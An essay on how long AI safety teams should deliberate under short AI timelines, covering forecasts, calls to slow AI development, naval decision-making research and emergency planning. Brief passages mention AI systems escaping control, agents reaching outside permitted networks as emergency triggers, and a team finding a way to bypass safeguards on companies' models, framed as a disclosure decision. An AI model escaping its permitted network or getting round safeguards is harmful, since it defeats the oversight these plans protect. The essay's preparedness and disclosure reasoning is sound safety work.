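Developers describe similar pressures in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which combines a survey with interviews of 24 people who do a lot of reviewing. They complain about larger and more numerous changes, poor quality, and authors who take too little responsibility for what their AI tools have written. This can tire reviewers, who then review superficially or not at all. But the developers also find AI reviewers useful for tasks such as understanding a change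 or deciding where to look first.

Some people in the industry think human review is now the bottleneck to getting the full benefit of AI. Others think a person should remain accountable at every step. Both could be right, because a company can leave easily reversed changes to an AI and keep its best reviewers for the code that handles payments.

The same arithmetic applies to research. Suppose the five researchers' 26 weeks would normally include two weeks of choosing an agenda, 20 weeks of experiments and four weeks of checking. If AI makes the experiments five times as fast, they take four weeks and the project takes ten. Choosing and checking then take 60% of the time, up from 23%. Even if the experiments took no time, the project would need six weeks.

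The team could use the time it saves to do more projects. At ten weeks each, it could fit 2.6 projects into the original 26 weeks, but with four weeks of checking per project, they would need more than ten weeks of checking in total. If the team still set aside only four weeks for all the checking, each project would get about a week and a half.

When experiments take less time and effort, it is also easier to choose an agenda by trying several instead of discussing them, much as Zuckerberg wanted Facebook to learn by releasing unfinished products. This would suit Nanda's advice well, since an AI can run dozens of crude tests in a day. But researchers still have to work out which surprising results are real. If they can properly examine only five results a week, running fifty experiments may only give them more chances to be fooled, unless they have a quick and reliable test for discarding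 most of the results.

AI reviewers could help check research, as they do software, though research is often harder to check. An automated test can show that a program runs, but it can't show that an experiment measures deception rather than, say, a model's confusion about the question. An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that did the work, especially if both are the same model, and its approval would then add little. The team would probably learn more by having one person who wasn't involved try to reproduce the main result.

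## Do short AI timelines favour faster decisions?

Short timelines favour faster decisions, but by less than people who call AI an emergency tend to assume. If AI will soon be able to automate most AI research, a wasted week takes up more of the time that is left, but so does a useless six-month project. People who argue for haste usually count only the wasted week.

### The argument for haste

The argument for faster decisions is roughly that little time remains before AI becomes powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that chances to prevent one disappear as companies finish training models and governments settle their policies. Safety work is worth less the later it arrives, because fewer decisions about those models and policies are still open. On this view, people should deliberate less and act sooner.

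This advice is easy to agree with because it leaves open how much less people should deliberate. Someone who used to spend three months choosing a project could follow it by taking three weeks or an afternoon. In the earlier worked example, a window one-tenth as long still justified more than a third as much thinking, although a very short window justified none.

Fast progress in AI is a reason to hurry some work and postpone other work, because later work isn't always worth less. OpenAI's coding agents roughly doubled their success rate on short research tasks between March and October 2026. If a project is mostly code that such agents will soon write well, a team that starts three months later may finish at almost the same time.

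### How short are the timelines?

In early 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario in which AI surpassed people at much cognitive work by 2027. In February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as expected and pushed its estimate of AGI's likely arrival later, to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Since then it has been moving its forecasts earlier again.

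| Published in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| February | AGI | 2029 to 2032 |
| April | AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers | Daniel Kokotajlo's median moves from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team working without AI | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November | The same AI researchers | Likely in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress |
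| November | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The rows describe different milestones, so they exaggerate some changes and hide others, but the forecasts still moved a lot in nine months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mainly to new models that could complete longer coding tasks than the forecasters had expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic surprised them. They inferred from it a speed-up that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance.

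That inference starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Restricted to futures that match this speedup, their model gives a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

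The methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because several rely on the same recent evidence from one company, Anthropic. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic's employees also report much bigger gains than its models show. Users of its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. They may overestimate the help they get, or much of AI research may not go faster when each researcher does.

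Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that report, draws a stronger conclusion from it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) says that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a "naive" extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

Other forecasters have expected slower progress, and recently they have done badly. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd has argued for fairly short timelines, though he says his own forecasts were also too slow. These results are a reason to distrust confident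 predictions of a slowdown, but they don't show when AI will automate research, because someone can underestimate 18 months of progress and still be right that the last steps will take a decade.

More surprises are likely, because outsiders don't see much of the evidence when it is new. METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with private data and found that it "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A team that set its pace by the AI Futures Project's forecasts would have slowed down in February and rushed in November, even though most of its decisions would have needed about the same amount of thought in both months.

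### What a week of thought costs

If a team expects one more year of useful work, a week of thought takes about 2% of that time. The share falls to 0.6% if the team expects three years, and rises to a noticeable 8% if it expects three months.

These shares leave out the time that a week of thinking might save. Suppose a wrong choice means the team spends 26 weeks on a useless project before starting again on a good one. The week of thinking then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of a wrong choice by more than 1/26, or about 4 percentage points. This threshold is the same whether the team has one year left or ten, because a shorter timeline raises the share of time lost to thinking and the share lost to a wrong choice by the same factor.

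They no longer cancel exactly if results lose value as time passes. If results lose half their value every h weeks, the week of thought has to lower the chance of a wrong choice by at most:

(1 − 2^(−1/h)) / (1 − 2^(−26/h))

This comes to 5 percentage points if results lose half their value every six months, and 7 if they lose half every three months. So even someone who thinks safety work is losing value very quickly needs only slightly more benefit from the week than someone who thinks it keeps its value for years.

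The calculation assumes that the team has time to start again. If the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027, a team that begins a six-month project in November 2026 won't finish it in time, even if it chose the right project. The team needs a project that can produce something useful in weeks, and spending a few days finding one would be worth far more than starting promptly on the wrong kind of work. Short timelines should probably affect which projects people choose more than how long they spend choosing.

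It also justifies only a single week's pause. A team that stops for a week every month loses 23% of its year, and the later weeks are unlikely to improve its choices as much as the first. The 4 points aren't guaranteed either, because comparing projects doesn't always reveal the better one.

### Time-scales and maps

Anna Salamon's *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* is mostly about working too hard, but her two principles also apply to thinking time. She says the right response to an emergency depends on how long it will last and how accurately people understand what would help. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage knows exactly what to do, so it may make sense for them to take a mind-numbing job with long hours. Someone who lacks that understanding may do better to protect their general abilities, even when time is short. She says her conclusion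 about AI depends more on people's poor understanding of what would help than on the time-scale.

The best objections to the post are in its comments. Rob Bensinger, who often writes about AI risk, loved the post but thought it pushed readers in one direction instead of describing the right balance. He said plenty of people need to hear something closer to the opposite, because they ask too little of themselves and could achieve much more if they used their time strategically. He also disliked treating AI and ordinary life as separate worlds. Parents who save for college because they want their children to have long, happy lives have the same reason to care whether AI kills their children.

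Salamon answered that she had not meant to write a rallying cry against burnout and wasn't looking for a balance. She thinks weighing costs against benefits works well in short crises that people understand fairly well, and much less well elsewhere. That is hard to turn into advice for a team that has to make a decision on Friday. Bensinger's point also applies to deliberation, since a warning against rushing helps people who rush but harms people who already take too long to decide.

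Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, defended long hours more directly, though he said he was very unsure. He suggested that some people are good enough to hire if they work obsessively for 60 hours a week but not if they work 35. For them, trying 60 hours might be the best choice even if they burn out and leave the field permanently. The case is strongest if work done now is worth much more than work done later, for instance because many more people will soon join the field.

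Salamon replied that she would agree if a single engineering project were all that mattered and each person had only a year or two to contribute. But in 2022 she didn't expect the decisive period within two years, and she saw no project that was most of what mattered. She also remembered telling herself in 2009 that she needed to work hard for only five or perhaps ten years, and could cut corners because she would be a negligible part of the effort after that. Thirteen years later she still didn't think she was negligible.

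The 2026 forecasts weaken half of this reply, because if Lifland and colleagues are right, there may be only a year or two left. The other half still holds, because AI safety still consists of many projects that people disagree about. Shlegeris's argument now looks fairly strong for someone with a well-understood task, such as running a standard set of tests on a model before its release. It is much weaker for someone still working out which task to do, because more hours on the wrong task don't help.

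Short timelines also strengthen an objection from the commenter steven0461, who asked how an hour of Egyptology or motorcycle repair could do more about AI risk than an hour spent thinking about AI risk. General abilities take time to become useful, and Salamon was comparing efforts over about five years. With one year left, learning a new craft is hard to defend on these grounds, though a week spent understanding the problem could still be worthwhile. Another commenter, TekhneMakre, compared the situation to a software project built on the wrong theory, which almost no amount of extra programming will fix.

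Salamon also warned that messages about an emergency spread partly because people are told to act and pass them on before thinking them over. She said this doesn't make any particular emergency false. She advised examining the claim slowly, or at least checking it afterwards if there was no time before acting.

The November forecast is a good case for such a check. Lifland and colleagues published it five days after METR's report, and said they had hurried because the topic was urgent. They admitted that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions, and asked readers for corrections. Publishing quickly was reasonable because they can correct a forecast in a day. If a researcher had read it and quit a job that evening, that decision would have rested on the same evidence but been much harder to reverse.

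### When the work might do harm

Another reason to reflect is that safety work might make things worse. A badly written law could do harm or concentrate power. A campaign could turn half the electorate against the cause. A technical method could make AI systems more useful and so speed up the race, and a weak safety test could give a company false confidence. People who don't know whether their work helps or harms need to keep checking. This is difficult for anyone working intensely towards a goal, because they have less time to check and more motive to believe the goal is good.

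This worry is much more serious for AI policy than for handing out malaria nets, where people can be fairly sure they are doing some good. Short timelines make it worse, because nobody will have years to notice the harm and reverse it. In the earlier worked example, it was worth thinking for about four days of a ten-day window if a wrong choice would do harm, but not at all if it would merely achieve nothing.

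The argument supports pushing less hard in a direction people have already fixed, but not trying less hard in general. Questioning a plan can be hard work too, and people who take time off may not use it to question the plan. The argument also applies only to uncertainty that thinking can reduce. A team can find out in a week whether its new test would help companies build stronger models, but it is unlikely to find out even in a year whether the world would be safer with one leading AI company or five. Doing nothing may also be harmful, so doubt about an action isn't automatically a reason to delay it.

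### Do the short timelines matter most?

Some people hurry even though they think short timelines are unlikely. They reason that if AI takes 20 years to arrive, other people will have time to deal with it, so their own work matters mainly if AI arrives soon.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, disputes this. They define leverage as how much good a person's efforts would do if a given timeline were right, regardless of how likely that timeline is. They compare three scenarios, in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

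They accept that fewer people will have worked on the problem by 2027 and that the risk of AI taking over is probably higher on that timeline. But a longer timeline gives the field time to grow and to understand the problem better. They put the past growth of effective altruism, a movement that supplies many AI safety workers, at 10–25% a year. At that rate, the people and money available would be two to six times as large after eight more years.

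They also estimate that, if people avoided a takeover, the future would be worth 30–50% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a sudden change in 2027 would be more likely to leave a few people in control of everything. Preventing a takeover would therefore do more good in the 2035 scenario. They describe the whole exercise as rough, and these percentages depend on guesses about politics decades ahead that few people could check.

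Their conclusion depends on people's roles and goals. Researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately probably have the most leverage over takeover risk if timelines are near the short end of a two-to-ten-year range. Funders have more leverage near the long end, because it is hard to spend billions well quickly. People who want to improve a future without a takeover, for example by preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if they have more than ten years.

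By these estimates, someone who gives a 20% chance to 2027 and an 80% chance to 2035 would be justified in planning for 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk five to six times as much in that scenario as in the other. If the November forecasts persuade them to raise the 20% to 60%, about the same reduction in both scenarios would be enough. MacAskill and Taylor's argument is therefore a weaker reason not to plan for 2027 than it was when published in January, at least for people who trust the AI Futures Project.

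Leverage helps people choose which future to prepare for, but it doesn't directly determine how fast they should decide. Someone could take a month to conclude that only 2027 matters. It does remove one reason for haste among people who think short timelines are unlikely, and it gives funders a reason to keep some money for later. But waiting has drawbacks on long timelines too. MacAskill and Taylor point out that some slow work, such as building up an AI safety community in China, has to start early to be ready in time.

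### Decisions with windows of days

Some decisions have to be quick because a vote, an incident or a product launch sets the deadline, and that deadline would be just as tight if powerful AI were 40 years away.

Draft laws are the clearest case, because a clause can be open to change for only a few days and even an excellent comment is useless after the vote. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for ways to control the pace of AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published the following week, made tentative proposals for American regulation. The group had recently published a long plan for an international agreement, so it had done much of its thinking before the letter came out. A group that started from nothing that week would have had to either publish late or do careless work.

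After an incident, the urgent decision is usually smaller than it seems. In the Medicare case, for example, OpenAI could have sent its warning before it finished investigating. People who treat warning and explaining as one decision either send a careless explanation or delay the warning.

Model releases fall somewhere in between. Outside testers may have only a few days with a new model, so they have to decide quickly which tests to run. Decisions about what a company requires of its next model can stay open for longer. In late November 2026 Anthropic postponed a large training run until January because it wanted stronger safeguards first. If an outside researcher had evidence about those safeguards, that evidence could still affect the run for at least six weeks. That is enough time to check the evidence properly, but not to start a new research programme.

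Nobody seems to have counted how many AI safety decisions have windows this short. The choices that take up most of people's working lives, such as which agenda to pursue, whom to hire and whether to change career, usually allow more time. Someone who has just spent three days fighting an amendment may find it hard to return to a normal pace for these choices.

### Making the window longer

If there is too little time to think, people can try to get more of it. In the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to slow down, which would be worth having even if nobody used it.

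In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down now. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, The Indian Express reports. Amodei wants companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, agree on common safety standards, and leave room for a global agreement that includes China, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* He prefers checkpoints to an open-ended pause. A model that reaches a certain level of ability would have to meet specific safety requirements before it goes further. He says slowing down is worthwhile only if companies use the time to make their systems safer.

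On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the training run. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, monitoring and similar work, and that more than 100 other employees are following them. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits they will make up for some of the delay. He says Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. Hours after his announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

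A successful slowdown would add far more working time than any individual could by deciding faster. Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety. Six more weeks before the first dangerous model would give them 6,000 more weeks of work in total. If the five researchers skipped one week of comparing agendas, they would gain five weeks of work in total.

However, one company's delay may add little to that total. If Anthropic is a month ahead of its nearest rival and stops for six weeks, the first dangerous model arrives only a month later, because the rival builds it. The rival might even speed up if it sees a chance to take the lead. This is the main practical objection to slowing down alone, and it is why the letter asked for an international effort. An agreement between countries has the same weakness if one of them cheats in secret, which Amodei acknowledges is a risk with authoritarian governments.

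China has already called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. A country that is behind would understandably suspect the leaders of wanting to stay in front. The same suspicion applies within the United States, because rules that hold back every company could suit one that is already ahead. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a share offering on 19 November, and METR found that the company's own progress had doubled in pace while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. That looks bad, but a self-interested proposal can still reduce risk, and a company that slowed down alone would fall behind and could hardly slow the rest of the industry.

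Forethought gives reasons to think that more time could be harmful. China and other authoritarian countries would probably have more influence over AI in 2035 than in 2027. More time could also mean more years in the period just before superintelligence, when the risk of war or engineered pandemics may be high. Today's systems also learn from human writing, which may make them easier to align than whatever replaces them. MacAskill and Taylor still estimate that the future is worth more with automation in 2035 than in 2027, but they aren't estimating the effect of a pause. In their comparison, longer timelines often mean that AI progress is naturally harder and stays fairly gradual even after AI takes over the research. If companies pause but keep buying chips, progress could instead jump when the pause ends.

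Other critics think the companies are proposing far too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make AI risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Anthropic hopes to set an example for other companies, but it does so while building ever more powerful models, which encourages them to do the same. Mowshowitz considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate". Lifland and colleagues want a pause across the whole industry, followed by an international agreement. They argue that companies aren't on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one.

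People who want to slow AI development also need to act quickly, because a pause that begins after a dangerous model exists is too late. If the November forecast is right, they have about a year to win the argument for a slowdown and design one that works. Shengjia Zhao, who signed the July letter, wrote beneath it that a slowdown works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Campaigners can ask for a slowdown this week without settling the details. Governments will need longer to decide how to measure a model's abilities, who may inspect a data centre, and what happens when somebody refuses, and mistakes in those rules could be hard to reverse.

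## How can an AI safety team decide how long to deliberate?

An AI safety team can set a time limit before it starts to deliberate, and agree on what it will do if it hasn't decided by then. For many decisions the limit should be a few minutes. A short test from research on naval officers helps identify decisions that deserve more time. The team can also do most of its thinking about emergencies before they happen. These practices come from different fields, and the evidence for them ranges from controlled experiments to one manager's experience.

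### The quick test

In the late 1980s, two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes. The crew of the USS Stark held their fire as an Iraqi jet approached, and its missiles killed 37 sailors. A year later the crew of the USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes training for officers who face this kind of choice.

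The training includes a quick test for deciding whether to stop and think. An officer should probably act immediately unless all of these are true:

- The risk of waiting is acceptable.
- A mistake would be costly.
- The situation is unfamiliar, or something about it doesn't fit.

In one incident off Libya, an aircraft appeared on radar close to an American ship and flew towards it at the speed of a military plane, ignoring radio warnings, then began to circle. One officer suspected an attacker whose radar had broken. But he and the captain kept thinking, because the ship wasn't yet in serious danger, shooting down a friendly plane would have been a terrible mistake, and attackers don't normally circle. The captain decided it was probably an American pilot with a broken radio, trying badly to fly the triangular pattern that identifies a returning friendly plane. He was right, but he had also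 readied the ship's weapons in case the plane was hostile.

The researchers built the training on interviews about incidents like this one. They found that less experienced officers stopped thinking as soon as their ship came within the official range of the other side's weapons. More experienced officers asked how close this enemy had come in the past before firing, and what the pilot would have to do first, such as change altitude. They often had more time than the manual suggested. Similarly, a safety team with a funder's deadline on Friday might find that the funder needs only a topic by then and can wait a month for the plan.

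Cohen and colleagues tested the training twice. In the first study, 40 officers had 90 minutes of training, and another 20 heard a lecture on problem solving and discussed their jobs instead. All 60 then judged the intentions of approaching aircraft and ships in a simulation. In one of the two scenarios, 77% of the trained officers agreed with an expert's assessment, compared with 43% of the others. In the other scenario, the training made no difference. The second study gave 35 officers four hours of training and had no comparison group. Agreement with the expert rose from 60% to 81% in one scenario and didn't change in the other. The training didn't make officers less confident in their assessments.

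These results give the training as a whole some support but show little about the quick test. The researchers paused the simulation to ask their questions, and the officers couldn't fire weapons or move the ship, so they never had to choose between thinking longer and acting. The expert had also designed the scenarios. *The effects of critical thinking instruction on training complex decision making* (Helsdingen, Bosch and colleagues, 2010) reports two field studies in which half the participants received instruction in critical thinking and the other half did the same exercises without it. The instruction led to better decisions in both studies, but these studies also tested the instruction as a whole.

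Freeman, Cohen and Thompson (1998), in *Time-Stressed Decision-Making in the Cockpit*, put 41 airline pilots in a simulated holding pattern near Washington's Dulles airport, with snow, repeated delays and eventually an accident on the only open runway. Twenty had enough fuel to wait 29 minutes before diverting to another airport, while the others could wait until after the exercise ended. Among the pilots with the most flying experience, those with less fuel diverted earlier. The less experienced pilots' timing was unrelated to how much fuel they had.

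The experienced pilots were no better at estimating how long they could wait, but they seem to have paid more attention to the estimate. This is a reason for a team to write down how much time it has and check its progress against that figure. However, the study was small, and nobody had taught the pilots the quick test.

The quick test works less well for research strategy because nearly every strategic choice meets its conditions. The choice is unfamiliar, a mistake would be serious, and a few days' delay rarely matters. The team learns that it should deliberate, but not for how long. Freeman and colleagues give a more useful version, which is essentially a quick check of the value of information. People ask whether reducing their uncertainty could change the decision, whether that change would affect the outcome, and whether the benefit is worth the time.

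### A limit, a default and a decider

If the team decides to deliberate, it should set a time limit before it starts, because another day is easy to justify once people are comparing options. The experiment in which a cut-off helped people divide their time gives this some support, but it involved only small choices. One way to set the limit is to list the questions whose answers could change the choice and estimate how long each will take to answer. For example, if the team is waiting only for replies from two companies, due on Thursday, the limit is Thursday.

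The team also needs a default, the option it will take if the time limit passes without a decision. Otherwise people will probably keep talking past the limit, which suits anyone who prefers to change nothing. The default should be whatever the team would choose today if that decision would be easy to undo; if not, the option that leaves the most other options open is safer. Someone who likes the default can get it by dragging out the discussion, so the team should choose one that most members could accept.

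If the team can't agree, one named person should make the decision. The fast firms in Eisenhardt's study worked this way, and in the simulated air crash the local authority coordinated better once the senior commanders had put it in charge. Neither study shows that naming a decider caused the improvement, but doing so takes very little effort. The decider could also be allowed to extend the time limit once, if they can name the evidence they are waiting for and the day it will arrive.

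When time runs out, the team can write down the questions it hasn't answered. According to Karnofsky, every GiveWell report used to end with a long section called "Questions for further investigation". Whenever staff decided to move on from a question, they added it there with their best guess. One such question was whether paying for bednets would lead governments to spend less on them. Karnofsky thinks GiveWell eventually got to nearly all of these questions, though it took years.

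The best guess is an important part of the entry. Karnofsky passes on Ajeya Cotra's advice never to leave a "to do" at a difficult point in a piece of writing, but to write the shortest version of what you currently believe. A blank makes it harder to tell how much work remains. For a decision, it would also help to note what answer would make the team reconsider. If a plausible answer would reverse the decision and an afternoon's work would settle the question, the team should do that work.

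Karnofsky treats deadlines more loosely. Early in a project, he sees a deadline mostly as a "deadline to have a better deadline". By 1 July, for example, he might find that he has covered a third of his questions and would need until September for the rest, so he would cut the project down. He recommends repeatedly estimating when the work will finish at its current pace, because people often examine the first two or three questions thoroughly without noticing that the whole list would take years at that rate. If the five researchers had ten days for eight questions and spent four days on the first two, they would be on course to take sixteen days.

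Loose deadlines make sense for a report, which may be of little use until it's finished. A firm limit suits a decision better, because the team can decide at any time with what it knows. Karnofsky's advice comes from his own experience, and GiveWell might have done equally well with other habits. It also helped that his co-founder, Elie Hassenfeld, consistently wanted to be much less thorough. Karnofsky thinks he ended up three times as thorough as Hassenfeld wanted and a third as thorough as he had originally intended. A team made up entirely of perfectionists would probably find the same methods harder to use.

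### Deliberating before the emergency

A team can respond to an emergency quickly without being careless if it has already decided what to do. Beforehand, it agrees on a trigger, an event people will recognise, and on what happens when the trigger occurs.

Many AI developers already have plans of this kind, called frontier safety policies, in which they promise to take particular safety measures if tests show that one of their models has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) recommend that China make such policies compulsory, and compare them to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. One Chinese framework they describe, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, has yellow lines and red lines. A model that approaches a yellow line gets extra protection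 and oversight, while crossing a red line can lead to limits on its release or further development. A small team could copy this by planning a minor response to an early warning and a more disruptive one to clearer evidence.

Several governments have also set triggers for reporting incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. With a rule like this, staff don't have to debate whether to warn anyone while they are still investigating, as OpenAI's staff may have done after the Medicare breach. The European code also states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may help people who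 hesitate for fear of blame.

Plans also have to reach the people who will use them. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the US government write plans for particular AI emergencies, define triggers for them, make clear which agency is responsible for what, and hold regular drills. In one of the paper's imagined scenarios, employees at an AI company worry that a new system will escape control, but don't know whom in government to contact. A plan should therefore include a name and phone number, so that whoever notices a trigger knows whom to call.

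Drills can show whether the planned response is as fast as the team expects. *Taking control* (2023), a proposal for an international AI body, recommends drills in which regulators measure how long it takes them to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. A research team could similarly time how long it takes to cut off an AI agent that has access to its servers. The team might expect this to take ten minutes but find that it takes three hours because the only person with the password is on a plane.

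Most of this is advice rather than evidence. Wasil and colleagues borrow from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) still lists a suitable emergency plan among its open research questions. In the first naval study, 13% of trained officers set out a contingency plan for opening fire at a typical pause, compared with 6% of the others. So a short course can get more people to make plans, but the study didn't test whether the plans worked.

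### When the trigger doesn't fit

One objection is that the real emergency won't look like the one in the plan. Wasil and colleagues accept that no scenario matches reality perfectly. The trigger can fail to go off in an emergency, or go off when there isn't one.

A team could miss an AI emergency because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure, as *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* points out. The cause might become clear only much later, if at all. OpenAI says it initially treated the Medicare breach as a technical matter, so a plan that applied only to "loss of control" might not have been used. A better trigger is something staff can see before they know the cause, such as an agent connecting to a computer outside its permitted network.

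Cohen and colleagues describe a case in which a trigger was met but acting on it would have been a mistake. An American cruiser was escorting a flagship through the Strait of Hormuz when two Iranian fighters began flying in widening circles, until the cruiser was within range of their weapons. They repeatedly locked their targeting radar onto it, which allowed the captain to fire under the American rules of engagement. But a real attack would have come in fast and low, not in circles in broad daylight. He concluded that the pilots were harassing him, held his fire, and put the ship's defences on high alert.

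The rules allowed the captain to fire but didn't require it, and this is a good model for other plans. A trigger should automatically start only actions that the team can undo, such as pausing an experiment, cutting off an agent's access or phoning the decider. A person should decide on anything irreversible. If pausing loses two days of work and ignoring a real problem would lose a hundred, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real problem is above 2%. But frequent false alarms can still do damage, because people start to ignore alarms.

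A team could look for gaps in its plan with an exercise from the naval training. An instructor told the officers that an infallible crystal ball had shown their conclusion to be wrong, and asked how that could be. Each time they found an explanation, the instructor ruled it out and asked for another. After about half an hour of practice, the officers began to think of exceptions without prompting. A team could try to explain how its trigger might go off without an emergency, and then how an emergency might happen without setting off the trigger.

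Some preparation is useful even when the plan is wrong. Kulveit and technicalities (2022), in *Case for emergency response teams*, say that people trying to reduce catastrophic risks have mostly started early on distant problems, and argue for teams that can respond to a crisis. People who have worked together before and know whom to call can adapt to an event that nobody described in advance. For a small organisation, keeping a contact list up to date and running one drill may help more than writing a tenth scenario.

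### Three decisions

The table applies these methods to three decisions that the five researchers might face. The time limits are judgments, not research findings.

| Decision | Can it wait? | Is a mistake costly? | Is it unfamiliar? | Time limit | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun a cheap experiment | Yes | No | No | 2 minutes | Rerun it |
| Publish a result that could be misused | Usually | Yes | Yes | 10 working days | Publish without the dangerous details |
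| Commit to an agenda for six months | Usually | Yes | Yes | 1 week | The agenda that led the first private ranking |

**Rerunning an experiment.** Suppose a researcher on a team of five gets a surprising result, and repeating the experiment would take an hour of her time. A 12-minute meeting of the whole team to discuss whether she should repeat it would also use an hour of staff time. She should decide alone, and rerun the experiment unless she can think of an obvious reason not to.

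A team should deliberate longer when an experiment takes a lot of resources or could do harm. If it needs a week of scarce computing time, the team should first spend an hour working out what result would change its mind. If it gives an AI agent access to the internet, a mistake could affect people outside the team, so someone should check the safeguards before every run.

If each run of an experiment has a 5% chance of a false positive, five runs have a 23% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). A researcher who keeps rerunning the experiment until she likes the answer can easily fool herself, so she should decide beforehand how many runs to do and report them all. If the first three disagree, spending half an hour finding out why would probably be more useful than doing a fourth.

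**Publishing a result that could be misused.** Suppose the team finds a way to bypass the safeguards on several companies' models. Other researchers could use the details to build defences, but criminals could use them too, and the team can't take them back after publication. The team can wait to publish if it warns the affected companies on the first day, since they need the information most. Someone who didn't write the paper should make the decision, because the writers have a career interest in publishing.

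Suppose that publishing everything would produce 10 units of benefit if nobody misused it and 100 units of harm if somebody did. Leaving out the dangerous details would produce 7 units of benefit and, for simplicity, no harm. If p is the chance of misuse, publishing everything is better only if:

10(1 − p) − 100p > 7

That requires p to be below about 2.7%. Few teams could reliably tell a 2% chance of misuse from a 5% chance, so the default is to leave out the details. The team can also add them later if they turn out to be harmless. Even the shorter version carries some risk, because other people can learn from it that there is something to find, so the decider should read it with that in mind.

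Ten working days should be long enough to ask two outside experts, search for earlier descriptions of the method, and learn from the companies how long a fix would take. After that, the team is unlikely to learn much more by talking. If the search shows that the full method is already public, the team could decide the same day, since holding back the details would protect almost nobody. If criminals are already using it, the team should publish advice on defences as soon as it can. If a company needs 30 days to fix its model, the decider could extend the limit to that date.

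**Committing to an agenda.** A week of thought is a reasonable limit. By the earlier calculation, it is nearly as good as the ideal length, and it leaves more time for the work.

The researchers could rank the four agendas privately on the first morning. If they all put the same one first and can't name a finding that would change their minds, they should stop deliberating. Otherwise they can spend the next few days on the questions that could change the ranking, such as whether a company will give them access to a model, and put the other questions on a list. On Friday the decider chooses an agenda. If they don't, the default takes effect.

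They should also agree on conditions for abandoning the agenda. They might decide to switch to their second choice if no company has given them access by week four, or if their method for detecting deception does no better than guessing by week six. These conditions are easier to set before anyone has spent a month on the project and wants it to succeed.

Good triggers also reduce the time the team should spend choosing. If the researchers could reliably recognise a bad agenda after six weeks, they would lose six weeks to a wrong choice instead of 26. To be worthwhile, a week of comparison would then have to lower the chance of a wrong choice by 17 percentage points (1/6) instead of about 4, which is a lot to expect. Two working days would have to lower it by only about 7 points, so two days would be a better limit.

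A collaborator's job offer that expires on Wednesday would shorten the limit too. The team should take longer if the commitment is harder to reverse than it first seemed, for instance because the funder won't allow a change of topic. If nobody can say what a failing project would look like by week six, the researchers should spend part of the week looking for an early experiment that would show whether the project is failing.
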